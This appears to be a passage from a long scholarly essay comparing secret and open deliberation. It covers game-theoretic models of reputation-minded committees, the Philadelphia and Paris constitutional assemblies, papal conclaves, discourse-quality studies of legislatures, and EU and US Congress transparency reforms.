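Stasavage's evidence comes from attempts to open up the EU's Council of Ministers. According to *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), he found that ministers tended to present a united front despite internal divisions, and that the Council used subsidiary committees to keep disagreements private. This fits the idea that ministers avoid revealing concessions to an audience. It is weaker evidence for posturing, since ministers who posture for different national audiences should clash in public, but these ministers apparently settled their differences elsewhere first.

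### Agreement as a sign of competence

Experts on a committee can damage one another's reputations by disagreeing. If two engineers inspect a bridge and only one thinks it is safe, one must be wrong, and an outsider who cannot tell which will think less of both. Visser and Swank (2005) built a model on this idea in *On Committees of Experts*. Competent members correctly judge whether a project is good, while incompetent members do no better than guessing. Outsiders see the committee's decision but not whether it was right.

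Once the committee has decided, even members who lost the argument gain from pretending to outsiders that everyone agreed. If members care equally about their reputations, they have no reason to mislead one another in private, so they share what they know before showing a united front.

Secrecy can still distort the decision. Suppose a project looks bad at first and the committee should approve it only if every member has private evidence in its favour. Outsiders can then infer from approval that the members agreed, while rejection may mean that they disagreed. Because agreement makes them look competent, members are tempted to approve the project on weaker evidence, even though approval is the unconventional decision.

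When some members care more about their reputations than others do, members can be dishonest with each other in private too. Those who care most have the strongest reason to exaggerate the evidence for whichever decision would make the committee look good. Visser and Swank compare this with the American decision to support the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The two CIA officials in President Kennedy's advisory group had helped develop the plan and were far too optimistic about its chances, while advisers with serious doubts mostly kept quiet. The comparison is imperfect because those advisers seem to have worried more about what the president and their senior colleagues would think of them than about what the public would think.

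Requiring unanimity can limit the damage if members cannot misrepresent their evidence, because it lets the member who cares least about reputation block a bad project. If members can misrepresent their evidence, this veto may encourage the others to manipulate the information they share.

In *Decision making in committees* (2007), the economist Gilat Levy models committees whose members want to appear competent. She finds that secrecy strengthens whatever bias the voting rule already has. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often under secrecy than they otherwise would. Publishing individual votes removes this effect and makes reforms more likely to pass.

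The two models predict opposite biases in a secretive committee because they make different assumptions about its members. In Visser and Swank's model, members don't know how able they are, and they all judge the same question. In Levy's model, members know their own ability, and each assesses a different aspect of the decision. Less able members hide by voting for the option that needs less agreement. For example, if a reform needs nine votes out of ten and passes, outsiders know how almost everyone voted, but if it fails, as few as two members may have opposed it, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

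With the right voting rule, however, a secretive committee in Levy's model may make better decisions than a transparent one.

Contrarian behaviour, in which officials deliberately go against what outsiders expect, comes from Levy's earlier paper (2004) about a single expert. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) calls this behaviour anti-pandering and groups Levy's 2007 committee model with models of conformity. Whether experts follow or defy expectations depends partly on whether they know how good they are. An expert who knows she is able can contradict the common view to show that she trusts her own information. Prat's manager lacks this self-knowledge. When Prat let his agents know something about their own ability, they conformed less, but his main results still held.

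Fear of blame is another reason to vote in public. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) study committee members who fear that interested observers will blame them for an unfavourable vote. Each member would rather avoid this pressure, but some of it can improve the collective decision, especially if the members or the voting rule are strongly biased against the alternative. In their model, public votes are better when members fear blame too little, and secret votes are better when they fear it too much.

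### A pre-meeting, worked through

The models so far assume that outsiders see whatever the rules allow. Swank and his co-authors asked what happens when members can hold their real debate somewhere else.

In the model, three committee members decide whether to change a policy, such as a central bank's interest rate. Conditions are equally likely to favour the change or not. Each member is competent with probability π, and nobody knows who is competent. A competent member's private signal is always right, while an incompetent member's signal is a coin toss. Members care about making a good decision and about the public's estimate of their competence, which starts out the same for every member. The public never learns whether the decision was right.

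Suppose π is 0.5, so each signal is right three quarters of the time. Suppose also that a change is worth 4 if conditions favour it and −16 if they do not, while keeping the old policy is worth 0. If all three signals favour a change, conditions are favourable with probability 27/28, and changing has an expected value of about 3.3. If only two do, the probability falls to 3/4 and the expected value is −1. The committee should therefore change the policy only when all three signals favour it.

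In a closed meeting, members share their signals honestly and the public sees only the decision. When conditions favour a change, each member receives a favourable signal with probability (1+π)/2. When they do not, the probability is (1−π)/2. All three signals are therefore favourable with probability (1+3π²)/8. For a particular member to be competent as well, conditions must really be favourable and the other two must agree with him, which has probability π(1+π)²/8. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the public's estimate of his competence after a change:

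π(1 + 2π + π²) / (1 + 3π²)

The same calculation for all the remaining cases gives the estimate after no change:

π(7 − 2π − π²) / (7 − 3π²)

With π at 0.5, a committee that follows the best rule will change the policy in 14 of every 64 decisions, on average. A given member is competent in 9 of those 14 decisions (0.643) and in 23 of the other 50 (0.46). A change makes him look better because it requires everyone to agree, whereas no change might mean that they were divided.

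If two signals favour a change and one doesn't, changing the policy would lower expected policy value by 1 but raise each member's reputation by 0.183. Members will be tempted to make the change if they give reputation a weight above about 5.5, meaning that they would give up 5.5 units of policy value to raise the public's estimate of them from zero to one. The public would then be wrong to treat every change as proof of agreement.

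The members cannot change the policy every time they have two favourable signals. If they did, a change would no longer indicate more agreement than keeping the old policy. Both decisions would leave the estimate at 0.5, and the members would gain nothing by making the wrong one. In the model, they therefore change the policy only sometimes in such cases. If the weight on reputation is 10, they do so about a third of the time.

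Publishing a full transcript removes this temptation. The public can judge members by what they said, so the decision itself no longer affects their reputations. With π at 0.5, any two signals agree with probability 5/8, so a member who wants to match the others does best by reporting his signal honestly. After that, the members might as well vote for the best policy.

The transcript also reveals who disagreed, with very unequal effects on reputation:

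| What the public sees | Estimate of a member's competence |
|---|---|
| Closed meeting, policy changed | 0.643 |
| Closed meeting, policy unchanged | 0.46 |
| Transcript, all three agree | 0.643 |
| Transcript, he is one of two in agreement | 0.5 |
| Transcript, he is the lone dissenter | 0.167 |

The estimate for a lone dissenter is π(1−π)/(1+π), and every member would like to avoid that position. Swank and his co-authors call two of the members governors, after the members of the Federal Reserve's board in Washington, and the third a president, after the heads of its regional banks. The governors work in the same city and can easily talk before the official meeting, but the president cannot join them.

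If the governors have opposite signals and say so on the record, each has an even chance of being in the majority or alone. Their average reputation is (0.5 + 0.167)/2, or 0.333. If they agree on a common line beforehand, and the public still believes the transcript, the president either agrees with them or becomes the lone dissenter. The governors' average reputation then rises to (0.643 + 0.5)/2, or 0.571. They lose nothing by meeting beforehand if their signals already match, so a rule intended to produce honest debate gives them a reason to agree on their positions in advance.

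The public eventually comes to expect governors who disagree to settle on caution, so it treats a joint statement in favour of a change as better evidence of agreement than a joint statement against it. This again tempts governors to exaggerate the case for change. With the numbers used here, they start doing so once the weight on reputation passes about 3.9, compared with 5.5 in the closed meeting.

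Whether the transcript still improves decisions depends on how much members care about their reputations. When reputation has a weight of 5, a closed committee always makes the best decision its signals allow, while governors who hold a pre-meeting sometimes don't. At a weight of 10, the closed committee wrongly changes the policy in about 9 per cent of all decisions, compared with about 5 per cent for the committee with a pre-meeting. The committee with a pre-meeting makes fewer of these mistakes because the president speaks honestly, and when his signal is unfavourable the governors cannot get their way by exaggerating. Swank and his co-authors conclude that transparency doesn't increase welfare once it has moved the debate into a pre-meeting, but their own comparison supports only a weaker claim.

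Their conclusion is safer when two favourable signals justify a change. Suppose the change is worth 7 in good conditions and −13 in bad ones. A closed committee has no reason to distort its decision, because a change and no change reveal equal amounts of agreement. If the governors disagree, the president's signal should decide. But if they have agreed in a pre-meeting to support the old policy on the record, they outnumber him even when his signal favours a change. The pre-meeting therefore wastes his information, though governors who care little enough about their reputations will not hold one.

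If all three members can attend the pre-meeting, the official session becomes a performance. The committee makes the same decisions as it would in secret, and the public learns no more about its members. If only the governors attend, the public at least learns when the president disagrees with them.

### Assumptions behind the results

In the pre-meeting model and in Prat's, getting a signal takes no effort, so publicity cannot make anyone prepare better. Holmström's model includes effort but leaves out the choice between policies. A transcript might make a real committee read its papers more carefully and then argue less honestly about them, and none of these models can be used to determine which effect would be larger.

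The models also simplify disclosure. Swank and his co-authors compare a closed debate with a fully public one, and they acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effects of the Federal Reserve's delayed disclosure. They also treat members as equals, though a powerful chair may be able to decide what the committee says. And they assume that a pre-meeting takes no effort and carries no penalty. A committee whose members live far apart, or face penalties for meeting without a record, would have less reason to hold one.

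Some results depend on which equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, people settle into. In Prat's model with visible actions, there is always an equilibrium in which officials ignore their information and outsiders learn nothing from the officials' actions. Prat compares the best equilibrium under secrecy with the best one under disclosure. This shows what each arrangement could achieve, but officials and voters may never reach those equilibria.

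Researchers also cannot derive from the theory how much weight officials give their reputations, which determines whether a transcript helps or harms the committee in the worked example. They have to infer it from behaviour. Renes and Visser, in *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, tested reputation-minded committees in a laboratory. Iaryczower and colleagues estimated the weight from Federal Reserve records and found that transparency improved decisions overall.

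## Closed constitutional conventions and papal conclaves

Historians have looked for the effects of an audience in real assemblies that met in public or in secret. In the cases they argue about most, publicity means that outsiders could hear the debate and, in revolutionary Paris, also learn how each member had voted.

### The rules at Philadelphia

On 28 May 1787, a committee of the Philadelphia convention proposed that any member could demand a roll call and have the votes entered in the minutes. Rufus King of Massachusetts objected that members would change their opinions so often that the minutes would fill with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia added that a written record would discourage members from changing their minds and, if the record ever became public, would help opponents of the finished plan. According to Madison, in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, nobody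 defended the proposal and the delegates dropped it.

The next day the delegates adopted the secrecy rule and allowed only members to read the journal. Madison records that they also agreed that day on how to reopen a decision. The convention could reconsider a vote on the day it was taken if everyone consented, or later if a member gave a day's notice and the others agreed.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast Democracy Paradox, the historian Katlyn Carter suggests some less idealistic reasons for the convention's secrecy. Closed sessions were common in eighteenth-century legislatures, although Britain's House of Commons had grudgingly admitted reporters from 1771 and some American states had also opened their sessions. The delegates may have feared foreign spies. They may also have worried about their legitimacy, because Congress wanted them to amend the Articles of Confederation and many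 arrived intending to do more.

Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, counts three crucial ways the delegates to the Philadelphia Convention breached their instructions. They wrote an entirely new constitution, asked state conventions instead of state legislatures to ratify it, and required the consent of only nine states instead of all thirteen.

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, disliked the secrecy rule. In a letter of 30 August, printed in the *Papers of John Adams, volume 19*, he called it an "abominable" precedent and attributed it to innocent intentions and "ignorance of the value of public discussions". He still expected good results because he thought the delegates were demigods, but he objected to the example they were setting for assemblies with worse members.

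Madison defended the rule in a letter to James Monroe, quoted by Teaching American History, saying it would protect free discussion and spare the country "a thousand erroneous and perhaps mischievous reports". But by August, newspapers were carrying a rumour that the convention meant to offer a crown to a son of George III, and someone inside the convention had to let it be known that the delegates had never considered a king.

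### Votes that came undone

The delegates used their freedom to reverse themselves. They first decided that the national legislature would choose the president, switched to electors on 19 July, returned to the legislature five days later, and settled on electors in September.

A group can keep reversing its decisions without any member changing his mind, so Madison may have been wrong to read the convention's reversals as delegates following the better argument. Suppose a third of the members rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Elster reports that the political scientist William Riker found such a cycle in the votes on the presidency. The convention also voted by state, so one delegate's departure could alter a state's vote. Without a record of individual votes, historians often cannot tell these explanations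 apart.

The last reversal is easier to explain. On 17 September, with the final copy ready for signature, Nathaniel Gorham asked to change the maximum size of the House of Representatives from one member for every 40,000 people to one for every 30,000. Madison reports that George Washington, who had presided all summer without entering the debate, spoke in favour because he wanted the public to have as few objections as possible. The delegates agreed unanimously. They changed the text because the public, who could not hear the debate, would judge its result.

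The same expectation made the delegates hide their disagreements. Benjamin Franklin said of his doubts about the constitution, "Within these walls they were born, and here they shall die". He proposed that members sign as witnesses to the unanimous consent of the states present, an ambiguous formula that Gouverneur Morris had drafted to win over dissenters. Mason, Edmund Randolph and Elbridge Gerry still refused to sign. The attempt to appear unanimous was much like the united front that economists predict from committees worried about looking divided, though Franklin said he was worried that the constitution would fail.

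### Madison's remark and where it comes from

Defenders of closed debate often quote Madison as saying that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if the debates had been public. The sentence comes from the *Journal* of Jared Sparks, a historian who visited Madison in April 1830 and wrote down Madison's view. Elster prints it as Madison's own, and Carter says that Madison wrote it late in life. Madison was 79 at the time of the visit, and was recalling events from 43 years earlier in which he had played a leading part.

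The same journal gives a reason to distrust such memories. Madison told Sparks that Alexander Hamilton had once denied proposing a president for life, and had cited Madison's copy of his plan as proof that he wanted a three-year term. In that copy, the president served "during good behavior", which could well mean for life. Madison was sure that Hamilton had forgotten.

The letter to Monroe is better evidence of why Madison wanted secrecy, but it makes a smaller claim. His larger claim to Sparks may be true for a reason he didn't give. If people had learned in June that the delegates were replacing the Articles, their states could have recalled them. *Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787* (Farrand, 1911) recounts that Robert Yates and John Lansing of New York left early because they felt their instructions did not allow them even to be present. Secrecy may have saved the constitution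 by keeping voters from stopping the delegates, whether or not it helped the delegates think.

### What else went on in the room

Elster finds some fine reasoning in Madison's notes, but also hard bargaining. On 30 June, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. He added that he didn't mean to intimidate anyone. The small states got equal votes in the Senate. Delegates from the slave states also threatened to leave, and got protections for slavery.

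Some members of the Philadelphia convention also had money at stake. Elster's *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* describes the debate over whether the new government should take on old public debts. Oliver Ellsworth, who held only federal debt, argued for taking on federal debt alone. Roger Sherman and Rufus King, who held only state debt, wanted the government to take on all the debts. Elster thinks an audience might have made Ellsworth include the state debts, because a principle that fitted his own investments so exactly would have been embarrassing to defend. This pressure, known as the civilizing force of hypocrisy, was missing because the convention met in private.

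### The galleries of Paris

Elster contrasts Philadelphia with the French National Constituent Assembly, which sat from 1789 to 1791. The assembly grew out of the Estates-General, which Louis XVI had summoned to deal with a financial crisis. It had about 1,200 deputies, compared with 55 in Philadelphia. Spectators filled the galleries, and newspapers printed the speeches.

Elster searched the records, which run to some twenty thousand pages, for a deputy who publicly changed his mind. He found none, though he admits he may have missed one. Deputies usually read out prepared speeches that did not respond to other speakers. They always argued from the public interest, at least in the hall.

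At the end of August 1789, three leading deputies bargained privately, outside the National Assembly, with Jean-Joseph Mounier, who wanted an absolute royal veto and a second chamber. They offered him both if he would accept limits on the king and the upper house. Mounier refused, saying later that he could not trade away a principle. He may also have doubted that the three could deliver the votes, or have felt sure of winning without them.

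He lost on both points. Radical deputies had insisted on roll calls, and lists of those who opposed radical measures circulated in Paris. Elster, following the historian Jean Egret, thinks fear of these lists did much to defeat the absolute veto and the second chamber. But the assembly rejected the second chamber by 849 votes to 89, a very wide margin to attribute to fear. Many provincial nobles had their own reason to oppose it, because they expected the great court families to dominate an upper house.

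Fear of a bad reputation could also make deputies behave well, or at least appear to. At Philadelphia, Franklin proposed that future senators receive no salary, so that nobody could accuse the delegates of creating comfortable jobs for themselves. His proposal lost by six states to five. In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre proposed barring every member of the French assembly from the next legislature, and the deputies agreed unanimously. Elster suspects that many of them were afraid to seem self-interested. As a result, the new legislature had no members with experience in the old one.

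The French deputies had good reasons to meet in public. Carter points out that the king tried several times to shut them down, and the watching public protected them. Elster doubts that they could have broken so cleanly with the old order in private. On the night of 4 August 1789, they gave up feudal privileges in a rush of fear, generosity and spite. When a bishop proposed abolishing exclusive hunting rights, a duke told his neighbours he would take the bishop's tithe in return, and moved to abolish it.

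The French constitution lasted less than a year after its adoption in September 1791, while the American one is still in force. How much the public galleries contributed to the French failure is hard to know, because the French assembly also had twenty times as many members, a hostile king, and soon a war. The French could have made their debates livelier without excluding the public by banning written speeches, as the British did. Ferejohn adds that the French assembly could make final decisions, whereas the American convention could only make a proposal, and he thinks the case for secrecy is much stronger for a proposal.

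### A secret draft before a public jury

The Philadelphia proposal went to state conventions, most of which met in public. Opponents complained that the delegates had shut the people out and were now telling them to take the plan or leave it. Randolph had refused to sign partly for this reason. Ferejohn notes that the right to refuse such an offer can be a very weak power, because people may accept a poor plan if the alternative is worse.

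It was stronger in 1787 than he suggests. On 12 September, Mason and Gerry asked the closed convention for a bill of rights, and every state delegation present voted no. The public took up the complaint at once. Massachusetts ratified by only 187 votes to 168, after supporters agreed to recommend amendments, and other states followed its example. Virginia approved by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. Open debate thus led to the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments, which became law in 1791.

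The voters in those conventions had to judge the text without a record of how the delegates had reached it. They did have the *Federalist* essays and statements from delegates on both sides. One delegate, Luther Martin, gave the Maryland legislature a long, hostile account of the proceedings. Maryland cast the only vote against leaving the papers with Washington, because it had instructed its delegates to report back.

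### The records come out

On the final day, King had suggested either destroying the journal or giving it to Washington, because he thought opponents would misuse it. James Wilson had once preferred destroying it but now wanted to keep it to disprove false stories later. The delegates kept the journal, but it proved to be poor evidence. Farrand reports that the secretary destroyed "all the loose scraps of paper" that he thought unimportant. When John Quincy Adams prepared the rest for publication in 1819, he found rough daily minutes in disorder. About a tenth of the votes were recorded without the question the states had voted on.

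Mason's fear that a record would give enemies something to use came true in 1808, when Madison was running for president. Edmond Genet, a former French minister to the United States, published extracts from Yates's private notes and arranged them to suggest that Madison had wanted to abolish the state governments. A fuller version of the notes followed in 1821.

Madison withheld his own notes from publication during his lifetime. Congress bought them, and they appeared in 1840, when no delegate was alive to answer for anything in them. Elster (2015) considers them invaluable because the members spoke in secret. But the members knew that Madison was taking notes. He sat at the front, and several gave him copies of their speeches.

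Madison also revised his notes in old age. Farrand could often tell from the faded ink where Madison had altered his record of a vote to match the printed journal, sometimes replacing a correct entry with a mistake. In more than fifty places Madison added material from Yates, whose notes he had condemned as full of errors. The long delay before publication protected the speakers, but it also gave Madison, the main witness, decades to change his record.

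### Spain and Chile

Few later assemblies have been as closed as Philadelphia or as open as Paris. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* observes that in modern constitution-making, committees make many crucial decisions before the full assembly meets. Spain did this in 1977–78, after the death of the dictator Francisco Franco. The drafting committee met in secret, and the parties agreed to submit drafts only of single provisions. They traded concessions over the Church, regional autonomy and economic policy. Parliament then debated the text in public, and about nine in ten voters approved it in a referendum. Spain's 1931 constitution, which a narrow majority had imposed on its opponents, lasted until the civil war.

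Chile came closer to the Paris model. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the constitution written under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. The Constitutional Convention of 155 elected members opened in July 2021 and broadcast its sessions online. Citizens could submit a proposal by collecting 15,000 signatures. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected the convention's 388-article draft.

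Openness gave the draft's opponents plenty to criticize. A radical article proposed in committee could appear on the evening news, and voters might remember it long after the full convention, where articles needed a two-thirds majority, had rejected it. At the closed Philadelphia convention in June 1787, Hamilton proposed something close to an elected monarch, but hardly anyone outside knew of it when he campaigned for the finished constitution a few months later.

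But the convention had problems besides the cameras. The Chilean right had won fewer than a third of the seats, so the other members could pass articles without it and had little reason to strike the kind of bargain that Spain's parties made. Chile then tried again with a draft from a small commission of experts and an elected council of fifty. The right dominated the council, and in December 2023 about 56 per cent of voters rejected that text too. Publicity may have hurt the first draft, but a majority that writes for its own supporters can lose a referendum whether or not it debates in public.

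### Counting constitutions

By comparing many cases, researchers might hope to separate the effects of secrecy from those of other factors. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, collected data on how countries adopted 460 of the 899 national constitutions issued between 1789 and 2005. They recorded who took part, such as an executive, a legislature, a special assembly or the public in a referendum.

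Many theorists, Elster among them, warn that a sitting legislature that drafts a constitution will give itself too much power. To test this, the researchers scored each constitution on 21 possible powers of parliament. Constitutions drafted by ordinary legislatures gave parliament no more power than those drafted by special assemblies. Constitutions from processes centred on an executive gave it significantly less.

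This measure covers who was in the room but not who could listen. A related study, *When Talk Trumps Text* by Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), covers all 138 new constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. Democracy improved afterwards in 62 countries and stayed the same or declined in 70. The results were better where citizens had taken part, and participation during drafting mattered much more than a referendum at the end. This counts against copying Philadelphia, where the public had no part until the draft was finished. But a drafting committee can consult citizens without letting them watch, for example by holding hearings in every province and then writing behind closed doors.

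Neither study can settle what secrecy does, because nobody assigns it to assemblies at random. A country already moving towards democracy is more likely to let its citizens take part, and also more likely to be democratic ten years later. Ginsburg and his co-authors raise the same problem about their own results. The secretive processes in their survey include Myanmar's, in which a military government took seventeen years to produce the 2008 constitution. Averaging that case with Philadelphia would not measure the effect of closed doors. Even in the two classic cases, the Americans closed the doors partly because they meant to exceed their instructions, and the French opened them because they needed a crowd to protect them from the king. Elster concludes that such histories can identify possible causes but not their net effect.

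### Under lock and key

The cardinals who elect a pope have taken secrecy much further than any constitutional convention. The word "conclave" comes from the Latin for "with a key". The current rules are in *Universi Dominici Gregis*, a law that John Paul II issued in 1996 and Benedict XVI later amended.

Only cardinals who were under eighty when the papacy fell vacant may vote. They swear to keep everything about the election secret, during it and afterwards, unless the new pope releases them. Until they have chosen a pope, they may not use telephones, send letters, read newspapers or follow broadcasts, and technicians search the Sistine Chapel for hidden microphones. Cooks, doctors and other staff take an oath too, and face excommunication if they break it. Elster mentions that confinement is also meant to keep the cardinals from spending their time on anything else.

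Each cardinal writes a name on a slip of paper, disguising his handwriting as far as he can, and carries it to the altar. There he swears that he is voting for the man he believes God would want elected. Three cardinals count the slips, and one reads out the names. The winner needs two thirds of the votes. John Paul's original law let the cardinals switch to a simple majority after about thirty unsuccessful ballots, so a bare majority could get its way by waiting. Benedict abolished that option in 2007.

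After the count, officials burn the ballots along with any notes the cardinals have made, and the smoke shows the crowd outside whether there is a pope. The only record that survives is a document listing the totals from each session, which the cardinal who administers the Church during the vacancy writes and gives to the new pope. It goes into an archive in a sealed envelope that nobody may open without a pope's permission.

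These rules protect voters from one another as well as from outsiders. The law forbids cardinals to promise their votes, on pain of excommunication, and the secret ballot makes such a promise impossible to check. A cardinal can also abandon a losing candidate without explaining himself to the candidate's supporters.

Most of the organised debate takes place in the days before the conclave, when cardinals of all ages meet in closed sessions called general congregations to discuss the state of the Church and, less openly, to assess each other. At one of these sessions in 2013, Jorge Bergoglio, the archbishop of Buenos Aires, gave a short speech about a Church too absorbed in itself. The speech impressed some of the cardinals who elected him as Pope Francis days later. It is public only because he allowed a colleague to release his notes.

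### The emperor's veto

The rules against outside influence exist because outsiders have interfered before. For centuries, the Catholic monarchs of Austria, France and Spain claimed the right to exclude a candidate they disliked. In August 1903, Cardinal Mariano Rampolla was leading the early ballots when Jan Puzyna, the bishop of Kraków, announced that Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria forbade his election. The other cardinals protested. Rampolla kept his support for the rest of that day but then lost it, and two days after the announcement the cardinals elected Giuseppe Sarto, who became Pius X.

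Historians still disagree about whether Rampolla could have won. He was well short of two thirds before the veto, and some cardinals thought him too close to France. Historians can follow the ballots only because participants talked afterwards, despite their oaths.

The emperor's message had reached the locked conclave because one of the electors carried it in. In 1904 Pius X forbade cardinals to carry such messages, on pain of excommunication, and John Paul's law repeats the ban. Sealing the room can stop outsiders from listening, but members who arrive with instructions have to be deterred in some other way.

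### An election with no hearing afterwards

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and 133 cardinals entered the Sistine Chapel on 7 May. The Vatican switched off its mobile-phone signal. The next day, on the fourth ballot, at least 89 cardinals chose Robert Prevost, an American who had spent much of his career in Peru and who took the name Leo XIV. Few commentators had made him the favourite. The quick result suggests that the cardinals were not holding out for their first choices, but they had also spent about two weeks talking beforehand. Nobody can say how much the secrecy helped, because there is no open papal election to compare it with.

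No outside body can ask those cardinals to explain themselves. They may not reveal how they voted, and the sealed totals would not show it even if opened. On Bovens's definition, they are not accountable to anyone on earth for their choice of pope. They do swear at the altar that Christ will be their judge, and a believer may take that judgment more seriously than a parliamentary inquiry.

The Church relies instead on choosing the electors carefully. Popes appoint the cardinals, and Francis had appointed about four fifths of those who voted in 2025. But this gives ordinary Catholics no control over the election, and it lets a pope shape the body that will pick his successor.

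The Philadelphia delegates drafted the constitution in secret, but they then had to persuade people who could reject it. They changed the draft on the last day with this in mind, and public objections led to amendments soon after. A conclave's choice needs only the approval of the man elected. If he is already a bishop, he has full authority over the Church as soon as he accepts, before the public hears his name.

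## Closed committee sessions compared with open ones

Philadelphia and Paris differed in so many ways that historians cannot isolate the effect of the galleries. Working legislatures allow closer comparisons, because the same members may discuss a bill in a closed committee and later defend it in an open chamber, and some legislatures have changed their rules on openness without changing much else. Some researchers have studied the effect of letting outsiders hear the debate, and others the effect of letting them easily find out how each member voted.

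### Scoring a speech

To compare debates, researchers need a measure of their quality. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which scores speeches against Habermas's ideal of debate. Coders read a transcript and pick out every speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. They then score each of these speeches on seven scales.

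| Scale | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off | The speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | No reason for the demand | At least two complete reasons |
| Content of the reasons | The interests of particular groups | The common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
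| Respect for other speakers' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | The speaker ignores them | The speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | The speaker holds to a fixed position | The speaker proposes a compromise that fits the agenda |

A reason is complete if the listener can see how it supports the demand. In a House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998, a Conservative asked the government to keep supporting a fair-play scheme but didn't explain why, so she got the lowest mark for justification. A Liberal Democrat defended the separate taxation of men and women by saying that it helps abused women find the courage to leave home. This counted as one complete reason and earned him the second-highest mark.

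Two of the index's designers separately scored the 56 relevant speeches in that debate and agreed on 91.5 per cent of their 504 judgements. Some of those judgements were easy, because no speaker complained of an interruption or offered a compromise. The two agreed only 73 per cent of the time on the level of justification.

Habermas also wants speakers to be sincere, but coders cannot observe sincerity, so the index leaves it out. This is a serious gap when comparing open and closed debate, because advocates of closed sessions complain mainly that an audience makes politicians insincere. A minister who is posturing can still give two complete reasons and outscore a colleague who honestly gives one. The shallow appeals to shared values that Chambers calls plebiscitory can also score well if the speaker connects them properly to a demand. The political scientist Carlos Rico Motos objects more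 generally that parliamentary debate is partly a contest, and that numbers alone cannot capture it.

### The committee room and the chamber

Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Marco Steenbergen applied the index to debates from the late 1980s and 1990s in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005) reported that debates closed to the public came closer to the ideal, mainly because speakers treated one another with more respect. Second chambers, less divisive issues and political systems built on consensus had a similar effect.

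Bächtiger and Beste (2017) report in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* that politicians justify their demands more fully in public but show more respect in private. An audience therefore seems to improve one part of a debate, as Mill would have expected, and harm another, as Madison would have.

Bächtiger and Lindell's *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* compares the average of the debates from the four countries with a closed Swiss committee's discussion of a new constitutional article on the country's languages.

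| Share of speeches with | Closed Swiss committee | Average, four countries |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more complete reasons | 53% | 39% |
| An appeal to the common good | 22% | 15% |
| Explicit respect for counterarguments | 26% | 12% |
| No respect for counterarguments | 10% | 24% |

The committee did better even on justification, where a public setting usually helps. But these gaps do not measure the effect of meeting in private. The four-country average mixes closed committees with open plenary sessions, and it includes bitter disputes over subjects such as abortion. Bächtiger and Lindell chose the Swiss committee as a model of good debate. Its topic was not very divisive, and its members wanted an answer that every language group could accept, so they would probably have mentioned the common good in public too. The committee does at least show that members in closed sessions do not always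 resort to bargaining over private interests.

The wider contrast between committee and plenary may have other causes too. By the time a bill reaches the chamber, members have often settled their positions and have little to gain from conceding a point. They can also prepare longer speeches there, which leave more room to give a second reason. Committee members sit in a small group and may have worked together for years. The closed sessions in these studies left records that researchers could later score, so they are not evidence of how politicians talk when nobody is keeping a record.

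Bächtiger and Beste admit that a transcript cannot prove whether a speaker wanted to reach an understanding or manipulate the listeners. Politicians may not believe the fuller reasons they give in public, and they may be courteous in private to win concessions. Bächtiger and Beste also discuss political scientist Gerry Mackie's warning that the conditions that improve debate, such as broad coalitions and closed meetings, make it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

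Steiner and colleagues found that unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions typically followed high-quality debates. Good debate may have led members to agree, but members who already agree also find it easy to be polite.

### Letters and opening positions in Brussels

Lobbyists often write about the same policy for both private and public readers. Naurin's *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* tested Elster's filter by comparing private letters from industry lobbyists in the European Union with documents they had written for the public. The public documents appealed to self-interest more often.

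The public audience may have expected lobbyists to fight for their industry, but an official who receives a lobbyist's letter has to defend the policy to colleagues, so the lobbyist does well to supply reasons the official can repeat. If so, private letters can contain public-spirited arguments without their writers being any less self-interested.

Naurin's comparison of letters with public documents has limits. The two may differ in purpose as well as readership, and Naurin discusses in an appendix whether they are comparable. The letters were also not perfectly secret, since he was able to read them, and careful writers may have anticipated that outsiders could. Finally, lobbyists don't have to agree on a decision, as committee members do.

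Negotiators in the EU's Council of Ministers have to reach decisions, and they represent governments with voters at home. In *Striking a pose*, Cross found that they took more extreme opening positions when they knew outsiders could observe them, as Stasavage's model of posturing predicts.

Cross (2013), in *Transparency in the Council of the European Union has increased*, found that the Council censors its records much more often when governments disagree, so the open negotiations were probably not the more contentious ones. If the hardest disputes tend to stay hidden, positions in the open negotiations should look milder, which would make the effect of publicity seem smaller than it is. Press attention is a more serious alternative explanation, because a law that many people care about may attract both demands for openness and extreme positions.

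An extreme opening position is also only the start of a negotiation. A government that demands a great deal at first may settle quietly months later and lose only time. Cross's result is evidence that observed negotiators begin further apart, but it doesn't show whether they reach worse agreements.

### Congress opens its drafting sessions

The best-known argument that openness ruins agreements concerns the US Congress. Before the 1970s, its committees often held hearings in public but usually closed their mark-ups, the sessions in which members draft and amend a bill. Both chambers recorded members' votes on the final passage of bills, but the full House amended bills in the Committee of the Whole, a version of the chamber with simpler rules, where nobody recorded individual votes. A 1970 law allowed recorded votes on these amendments. The House in 1973 and the Senate in 1975 adopted rules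 that opened mark-ups unless a committee voted to close them.

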